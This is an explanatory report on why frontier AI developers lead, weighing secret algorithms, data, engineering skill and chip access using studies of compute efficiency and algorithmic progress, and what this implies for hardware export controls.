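# Why Leading AI Developers Are Ahead: Secret Algorithms, Engineering or Chip Manufacturing, and What It Means for Hardware Controls

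## What a lead in AI is made of

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability reached so far. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2025 that there were three to six such companies, counting only those that can both build these models and raise the capital to keep going. *Leading AI companies*, a running dataset from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

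Observers disagree about what keeps these companies ahead. Some credit secret algorithms and theoretical insights. Others credit engineering skill, the ability to make huge computing clusters work, and access to chips that very few firms can manufacture. The disagreement matters to governments that restrict the sale of AI hardware, because ideas are much easier to take to another country than a chip factory is.

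### Making a frontier model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and adjust the balance of topics. During pre-training, the model predicts what comes next in this material, and after each error the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

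Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on chosen examples. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a human or an automatic checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Automatic checking works especially well for mathematics and programming. Amodei likens pre-training to learning by imitation and reinforcement learning to learning by trial and error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent improvements increasingly to post-training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer.

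Most of what AI developers spend on computing for research and development goes to work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of models it released. The share was 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data (training material that other models generate), basic research and models that were never released. Developers need trial runs because a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. A follower who already knows which methods work could in principle avoid much of this spending, but Denain and Wu could not establish that followers do, because they had data on only three companies and their estimates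 had wide error margins.

### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) use the standard approximation of six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

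A better method or better data lets a developer reach the same performance with less training compute. The compute efficiency gain is the factor by which the compute needed falls, and an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by that gain. Suppose a follower trains with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a leader with ten times as much, 6 × 10²⁵. The leader then finds a method with an efficiency gain of three. While the method stays secret, the leader has an effective compute of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the follower's. Once the method leaks, the follower's effective compute also triples and the leader's advantage returns to tenfold. To catch up, the follower would then need a tenfold efficiency gain that the leader doesn't have.

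The tenfold gap in this example is realistic. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

This multiplication is inexact for two reasons. First, some gains are scale-dependent, meaning they grow with training compute, so a published method can help the leader more than the follower who copies it. Second, distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, reduces the resources needed to reach a level that another developer has already reached. It helps much less in going beyond the strongest existing model, and Epoch AI notes that the definition of effective compute partly breaks down for distilled models.

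### Five sources of a lead

An algorithmic insight is an idea about model design or training that anyone could use after reading a description of it. The best-known example is the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most leading models still follow. Research staff hold the unpublished insights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that these are spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of them. Insights reach rivals through papers, employees who change jobs, and theft, and rivals also make discoveries of their own. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room to capture talk about the company's technology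 (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Chinese companies could obtain American secrets through cyber intrusion and insiders, among other ways, but warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest on theft alone.

Data and training recipes are harder to classify. A recipe specifies which data to use, in what proportions, and which reinforcement learning tasks to set. It may fit on a few pages and leak as easily as an algorithm. The datasets are bulkier, but a rival can copy the files or buy some of the material from the same suppliers, such as Surge AI, which has revenue of more than $1 billion. It can also use distillation to capture part of what the stronger model learned from the data. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data may account for most of the efficiency gains that people usually attribute to algorithms, but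 concedes that the numbers do not clearly add up.

Engineering skill is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in documents. Amodei distinguished it from simple ideas, such as a small change to the Transformer, which he said competitors discover independently or hear about before long. Other things are "really hard to implement from an engineering sense," he said, and groups of people hold the know-how together, which makes it harder to leak. A rival can hire a team or spend years building one. Stolen files might also be less useful than expected. A reader commenting on *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay from the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote that a person who could read everything inside a laboratory would still learn less than one who could run experiments there.

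Hardware integration means making chips, memory, networks, power and software work together as one training system. Its effect can be large. For their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training runs use between 15 and 35 percent of the chips' peak speed for useful arithmetic. A developer at the top of that range gets more than twice as much training out of the same chips as one at the bottom. Anyone who compares models by FLOP will count this difference as extra compute, even though it comes from skill. Both developers and the companies that build and run data centers have this know-how, and a rival can rent some of it along with the machines. For example, SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

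Chip manufacturing is a fifth source of a lead, even though AI developers do not make chips themselves. Google designs its own chips and other developers buy or rent chips designed by firms such as Nvidia, but the designers send their files to another company's factory. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that a silicon wafer passes through hundreds of steps there, and that a small fault in any of them lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. The know-how belongs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, memory makers such as the Korean firm SK Hynix, and toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands. A thief with all of Nvidia's design files would still need a factory that could make the chips, and learning to run one takes years of practice. For an AI developer, a lead from this source therefore depends on access to chips, through money, contracts and permission to buy. According to Epoch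 AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025.

### The chip supply chain and what a control restricts

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the AI chip supply chain, from design to data center. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send the designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints the processor, or logic die, with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML builds. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and the finished chips go into servers and data centers. A shortage at any step holds up the whole chain. In 2025, the four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM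 and of the relevant packaging capacity, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei's AI chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain because US controls cut the company off from TSMC.

Hardware diffusion is the spread of advanced AI chips, of access to them, and of the ability to make them, to more countries and organizations. Hardware controls can target each of these. The United States restricts exports of finished chips to China, and together with several allies it restricts logic dies, HBM and the machines that chip factories need. Access is the least restricted of the three, since a company barred from importing a chip may still be able to rent one in a foreign data center. Hashim calls this perhaps the biggest loophole in the current rules in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. In the example above, a control lowers a rival's training compute. It affects the compute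 efficiency gain only indirectly, because a rival with fewer chips can run fewer of the experiments that lead to better methods.

### Two positions and what they predict

The case for secret algorithms begins with how much compute a good idea can save. RAND, which published the work of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, counts algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 essay *Lock down the labs*, from *Situational Awareness*, predicted that within a few years the breakthroughs then under development would matter more than a cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and that their theft would do more damage than export controls could prevent.

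On the other side, Redwood Research's essay argues that AI companies do not have much secret sauce, meaning whatever lets one developer get more performance than others from the same compute. Its main evidence is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data. It concedes that distillation probably raises the open models' scores, so their makers' algorithms may be further behind than the scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues, without relying on that comparison, that ideas flow in both directions between rich and poor developers, and that testing new ones takes a great deal of compute. If so, the companies with the most chips also tend to find the most methods, and their secret algorithms are often a result of their compute.

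| | If secret algorithms explain the lead | If engineering and chips explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of catching up | Uneven: rivals jump forward when an idea leaks or someone rediscovers it, even with few chips | Gradual: rivals gain as they add compute and practice, and fall back if the leader adds compute faster |
| A newcomer with money and chips but no secrets | Stays behind despite its spending | Approaches the frontier once its staff can run large clusters |
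| What a thief would want | Code, research notes, a talkative employee | Chips, or the finished weights, which embody compute already spent |

The right-hand column combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. If chips alone made the difference, a rich newcomer could catch up about as fast as suppliers could deliver them. If tacit engineering knowledge matters as much, the newcomer must also hire experienced teams or learn from its own expensive mistakes, and a thief could steal little of that knowledge. Stolen weights are valuable whichever view is right, but they give the thief one model without the ability to train its successor.

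On Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities, the best open-weight model, from Z.ai, performs as well as closed models did six or seven months earlier. A lag of that length could mean that there were few secrets to begin with or that there were many and they leaked, so the speed of catching up is not enough to explain a lead. Comparing developers who used the same amount of training compute is a better test, because the number of chips cannot explain any remaining difference in their models' performance.

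## Statistical studies: how much compute explains and how much is particular to a company

Mertens and colleagues made this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran for open-weight models, and the scores for closed models come from other sources. They wanted to find out how much of the difference in scores is associated with compute, how much with the release date and how much with the company that developed the model.

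### The regression

A score cannot rise above 100 percent, so extra compute adds fewer and fewer points near the top. To allow for this, Mertens and colleagues corrected the scores for lucky guesses and converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)). A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and a score of 73 percent has log-odds of 1. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect

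The compute coefficient means that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, enough to take a model from 50 to 69 percent. The period effect represents progress shared by the whole field and has one value for each of the three periods. The company effect is the same for all of a company's models and measures the company's advantage over small developers, and the model effect is whatever remains.

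Companies that train with a lot of compute may also have better methods, so the two effects are hard to separate. Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the model in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Suppose compute alone explained 40 percent of the variation in scores, company alone 25 percent, and both together 50 percent. Compute adds 40 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 32.5 percent, and the company's share is the remaining 17.5 percent. The method splits the 15 points of overlap evenly between compute and company, regardless of which one caused it.

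Compute explains about 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models and 45 percent among major developers. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18 percent to company effects, although that share reaches 34 percent in one of their samples split by model size. Shared progress explains 3 to 10 percent. In the full sample, 47 percent of the variation is unexplained.

Secret algorithms may account for some of that unexplained part, because the equation gives each company one fixed effect for the whole two and a half years. If OpenAI had a method that put it ahead for six months before its rivals adopted it, the advantage would show up partly in the model effects and later in shared progress. On the other hand, Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, engineering excellence and teacher models for distillation in the company effect, along with secret algorithms. Skill at getting more useful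 arithmetic out of the same chips falls outside the company effect, because the regression counts it as compute.

### Company effects as multiples of compute

Effects in log-odds are hard to picture, so Mertens and colleagues convert them into a compute factor M, the multiple of compute that would raise the score by the same amount. Multiplying compute by M adds 0.789 × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds, so an effect of size δ corresponds to M = 10^(δ/0.789). For shared progress between the first period and the last, δ is 0.692, which gives M = 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5. A developer in early 2023 therefore needed about 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to reach the same score.

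The same formula turns the company effects into advantages over small developers:

| Company | Effect in log-odds | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

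The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to use. With a standard error of 0.692, the 95 percent confidence interval for OpenAI runs from a fifth of the small developers' efficiency to about 550 times it. These three companies trained with far more compute than the small developers, so a slight change in the coefficient on compute greatly changes their estimated company effects. The study also includes few of their models. It is good evidence that some companies use compute better than others, but it can't establish how large an advantage the companies at the center of the dispute have.

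Microsoft's high factor is probably due in large part to data. Its entries include the small Phi models, which it trained largely on textbook-like material generated by other models. The compute figure for a Phi model leaves out the compute used to train and run those other models.

DeepSeek's factor is low partly because Mertens and colleagues overestimated its training compute, so DeepSeek was more efficient than the table suggests. Its V3 model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reported 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Mertens and colleagues assign V3 about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which counts all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eighteen times less. DeepSeek's hardware records fit the lower number. Pre-training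 took 2.66 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, and even at their peak 8-bit speed those chips could have performed only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

Models from the same company also differ widely in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues find that, after allowing for company and release period, major developers' models at the 10th percentile of efficiency need 41 times as much compute to reach a given score as those at the 90th. If a company's lead came from a secret it could apply to everything it trains, its models should be more alike. But the spread also reflects models that specialize in other tasks, companies' improvement over time, and errors in the compute figures, like the one for V3.

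### At the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues examine what moved the frontier by comparing the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rises from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. They estimate that training compute rises from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, a factor of about 5,000. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, so this increase of 3.7 tenfold steps adds 2.9, more than the entire rise. Shared progress adds 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's company effects adds 0.3. The model effects subtract 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the equation predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute, while Llama 2 scored higher than predicted.

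The study's best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a slightly different calculation. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute's share of each model's total log-odds and got 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. This share depends on where the counting starts. The published coefficients give both percentages if compute is counted from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Llama 2 used. Starting from 10²² FLOP would give about 52 and 81 percent. The change in log-odds between the two models does not depend on a starting point, so it is the better number to test.

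Among small models, methods matter much more. Google's Flan-UL2, trained with 10^23.1 FLOP, was the first model in the comparison to score at least 15 percent. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with a fiftieth of the compute. Using less compute lowered Minitron's score by 1.4 in log-odds, but shared progress raised it by 0.7 and the difference between Nvidia's company effect and Google's raised it by 0.8. With small developers included, the reduction in compute was 8,000-fold. Minitron's reduction is partly an accounting effect, because Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and distilling it, and the compute figure omits the larger model's training.

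The contrast between large and small models is partly arithmetic. A method equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute matters much more between two models of similar size than it does next to a 5,000-fold increase in compute. This limits what we can infer about competition from the frontier result, because it compares 2023 with 2025, and rivals at any one time are much closer together. If one company has ten times the compute of another, the equation gives it an advantage of 0.789 in log-odds. OpenAI's estimated company effect is about the same size, at 0.805, though the estimate is imprecise. So even if compute explains nearly all of the frontier's movement over two years, a company's own methods and data could matter as much as its chips when it competes with a rival.

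### GPT-4.5's compute

For closed models such as GPT-4.5, whose size OpenAI has not published, the study relied on *Models Table*, a public list compiled by the consultant Alan D. Thompson, who is not the Thompson who co-authored the study. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. In an account of his methods, Thompson (2026) includes jumps in MMLU-Pro scores among the signs he uses to judge a model's size. This makes the reasoning partly circular, because a high score can raise the compute estimate that the regression then uses to explain the score. Thompson puts his margin of error at about a factor of two. He reports that his estimate of 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3 matched the company's later disclosure, although the public list still shows 928 billion.

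Estimates from hardware are much lower than the study's figure of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent of peak speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the study's figure is seven to thirty-two times as high. Even 100,000 chips running for 165 days at their full 16-bit speed would reach only 1.4 × 10²⁷. A separate Epoch AI table lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a warning that the estimate is imprecise. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips. He estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips for all its work at the start of 2025.

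The coefficient on compute is also in doubt. When Mertens and colleagues fit the equation only to the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient falls from 0.789 to 0.467. The 3.7 tenfold increases in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 then contribute 1.7 to the rise in log-odds, about two-thirds of the total. In the same fit, shared progress contributes 0.8 and the difference between OpenAI and Meta contributes 0.7. Both effects are equivalent to a larger increase in compute than in the full sample, because each tenfold increase now raises the log-odds by less. Shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.799/0.467), or about 51, compared with 7.5 in the full sample.

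The following table combines the two uncertainties. Each cell gives compute's contribution to the rise in log-odds from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, with its share of the total rise in brackets.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Coefficient 0.789 | Coefficient 0.467 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as in the study | 2.9 (115%) | 1.7 (68%) |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, within the range from chip counts | 2.0 (80%) | 1.2 (47%) |
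| 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's lowest figure | 1.5 (59%) | 0.9 (35%) |

The right-hand column probably overcorrects in its lower rows. If the study overstates the compute of the largest closed models, their scores will seem to rise slowly with compute, which alone would lower the coefficient. Correcting the compute figures would raise it again. A fair reading of the table is a range of about half to four-fifths, and compute is still the largest single factor in most of that range.

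To address doubts about the outside estimates, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depend on them. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, which scores 73.2 percent, and compute is again the largest contributor to the rise from Llama 2, at 1.5 in log-odds. But this check uses the inflated compute figure for V3. Based on its active parameters, V3 used only about four times as much compute as Llama 2, which contributes 0.5 to a rise of 1.8, or roughly a quarter. (The parts of the published breakdown also add up to 1.2, not the stated total of 2.5.) With V3's compute corrected, the check suggests that better methods and data contributed more to the rise than compute did.

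The results held up better in their other checks. Dividing time into quarters, fitting a smooth trend or using a different S-shaped curve barely changes them, and the coefficient on compute shows no statistically significant change over time. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, compute accounts for about 73 to 75 percent of frontier performance, shared progress is worth a factor of 11, and the spread within companies grows to a factor of 186. All of these checks use the same compute figures, so they can't correct for errors in those figures.

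*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) gives some further support for the role of compute. It examines the best scores that models reach after post-training at each level of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks this upper limit stayed fairly stable as newer models came out, so later developers, whatever secrets they had, did not get far beyond the best earlier results for the same compute. The average developer could still have become 7.5 times more efficient, because the average rises when ordinary developers catch up with the best practice.

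### Reasoning models

The study leaves out reasoning models, which developers train through extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues had no data on the compute these models use while they reason. When they add the ten excluded models, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor.

Reasoning models became dominant at the frontier soon afterward. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks despite using less training compute. It attributes this to new post-training techniques, which it roughly estimates cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold. That exceeds the 7.5-fold gain the whole field shared over the earlier study's period, and it occurred at the frontier,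 where that study found that methods mattered least.

The same episode also gives some evidence that compute matters. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used a smaller model because applying the new techniques to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and more compute for experiments than it could spare. Post-training had also started at only about a hundredth of pre-training compute, so a company could multiply it while adding little to the total. Epoch AI expected this to last little more than a year, after which further gains would again require larger training budgets.

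### The longer record

RAND's figure for algorithmic progress, a halving of the compute needed about every eight months, goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. The prediction error, or loss, falls as a model gets more parameters N and more training data D. Leaving out a constant that they could not estimate well, their equation is:

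L = A/(q_N N)^α + B/(q_D D)^β

The multipliers q_N and q_D represent better methods and grow at a steady rate each year, so a later developer gets more out of the same parameters and data. Ho and colleagues calculate from these rates that better methods alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

This kind of rate, extended from 2014 to 2023, gives an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues call that a naive extrapolation and never observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data. Some gains depend on scale, so gains from different years cannot simply be multiplied together. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years. A Shapley decomposition like the one in the later study attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to compute and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The algorithms' share includes better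 data, which the equation cannot separate. The Transformer was the largest single innovation, with an estimated gain of 7.2 times (range 3.3 to 46).

Estimates for recent years depend on which models they include. The 7.5-fold shared gain in Mertens and colleagues' data took a little over a year and a half. That is about 3.5 times a year, close to the roughly threefold annual gain of Ho and colleagues. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training and counts only the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Its estimate therefore describes how fast the compute needed to repeat what others have done falls, much like the 50-fold and 8,000-fold savings among small models.

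Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all developers are equally efficient in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI. Such differences bias all these estimates because developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better methods lead them to use less data, it overestimates progress.

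The bias could be large. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, the exponent on data, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression puts it at about 0.04. They divide by β to get the rate of progress, so a value that is too low makes progress look too fast. Whitfill's first guess is that they overstate the rate about ninefold. He stresses that other differences could explain the gap, and Ho and colleagues attribute it to the scale of the models in their data. Applied to the whole rate, a ninefold correction would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. That seems too low, since in one translation test that Ho and colleagues cite, a Transformer matched an older design with 61 times less compute. When Whitfill simulated data with a true rate of 45 percent a year, he got an estimate of 16.5 percent if models with better methods also had more data, and 93 percent if they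 had less.

Mertens and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their company effects absorb lasting differences between developers, but choices within a company remain a problem. If OpenAI tries several recipes on small models and then uses the best one for its largest training run, the regression will count the recipe's benefit as an effect of compute. Whitfill suggests looking for cases where something unrelated to a company's methods changes how much compute it has, or running experiments in which researchers set both the compute and the algorithm.

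## Training experiments: which algorithms matter and what it takes to find them

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments of the kind Whitfill suggests. They trained small language models with and without the best-known design changes to find out which could explain the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' trend implies for the years up to 2023. Most of the changes save little compute. Nearly all of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct comes from two changes, both public for years, that save more compute as training runs get larger.

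### Small gains from most changes

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one component of a working system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. Gundlach and colleagues started from a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | What it does | Compute efficiency gain |
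|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalization | Rescales the numbers going into each layer instead of those coming out | 1.87 |
| AdamW | Adjusts each weight with its own step size | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Changes the calculation inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Simplifies the rescaling | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Change how fast the weights move over the run | under 1.05 |

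The combined effect of these changes is smaller than the product of their individual gains. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four parts of the design together to make a 2017-style Transformer, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the individual losses gives 3.55. They also measured a 7.9-fold gain for the modern Transformer over an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the dominant design in language modeling before 2017, while multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7. They explain that the parts of a modern design work well together, so an old part does more harm in a modern model than it did in the models of its time.

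Ten unpublished tweaks that each improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2 would give a company a 6.2-fold advantage if their gains multiplied, but the real advantage is probably smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other studies for changes they could not test: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, up to 3 for better data and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total gain for small models is about 76-fold, a factor of 290 short of the 22,000-fold gain.

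### Two gains that grow with compute

To look for the missing factor, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 20.5 million and 29 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate separately for each design. They fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with compute C:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The constant 1.9 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, so no model can get below it. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers therefore improved scaling far more than six years of tweaks to the Transformer, which hardly affected it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. On the fitted curves, each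 tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the Transformer's advantage.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Using published scaling formulas, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction gives a gain of only 1.2 times for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 times at 10²⁴. This assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which Gundlach and colleagues could not confirm for many models.

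For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the gains multiply as follows:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360 |

Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes, in the first two rows, multiply to 1,309. The base-10 logarithm of that is 3.12, which is 88 percent of the logarithm of the total gain, 3.53. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the total gain. They suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions they did not test, and errors in their own exponents.

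The gains from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because training can reinforce a solution only if the model sometimes finds it, and very small models hardly ever do. Forethought considers the evidence for this suggestive and notes that nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

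### Why a public algorithm can favor the developer with more chips

Suppose a leader has ten times the compute of a follower, and both train LSTMs. Both then switch to the Transformer after someone publishes it. On the fitted curves, the leader gains slightly more than twice as much from the switch, so its advantage in effective compute grows from ten to more than twenty, measured by the compute an LSTM would need, even though it has kept nothing secret. The advantage would have stayed at ten if the Transformer reduced the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones.

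The size of this effect depends on how it is measured. Once both companies use Transformers, the follower still needs ten times its present compute to catch up, but the leader's model is better by a wider margin. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by 14 percent with LSTMs and by 19 percent with modern Transformers, so the better algorithm makes extra chips more valuable.

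The measured yearly rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in compute, which grows every year. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant because they assume that the mixture-of-experts gain is always twofold. Part of the progress that Ho and colleagues measured could therefore come from applying one old idea to larger and larger training runs, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas.

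### How secure the extrapolation is

The training runs used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated to a run ten thousand times larger. Epoch AI's newsletter essay about an earlier version of the paper, whose estimates went up to 10²³ FLOP, describes this as "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain changes if the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25 percent larger or smaller. If they hold the curve to the loss they measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. If they change only the exponent, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million times, but that test is too severe because it also shifts the predicted losses in the range where they have measurements. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain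 in every case, so their share is a more reliable result than the total.

The curves fit the data very closely, but tuning is a more serious worry. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time on large LSTMs, so the LSTM's exponent may partly reflect poorer tuning. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100s, which are chips from 2017. A group with a modest budget could repeat them at a hundred times the scale, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

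### Better data or better algorithms

Anson Ho, who led the study behind the 22,000-fold figure, now thinks that much of the progress attributed to algorithms comes from data. In the essay for Epoch AI, he compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. His best guess for total progress, about tenfold a year, would make the later model's methods a million times more efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that gain. He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that data explains it. Developers have moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, much of it aimed at the tasks used to test models. Distillation shows how much compute this can save. The small model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 percent of the compute, not counting the compute used to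 train the teacher.

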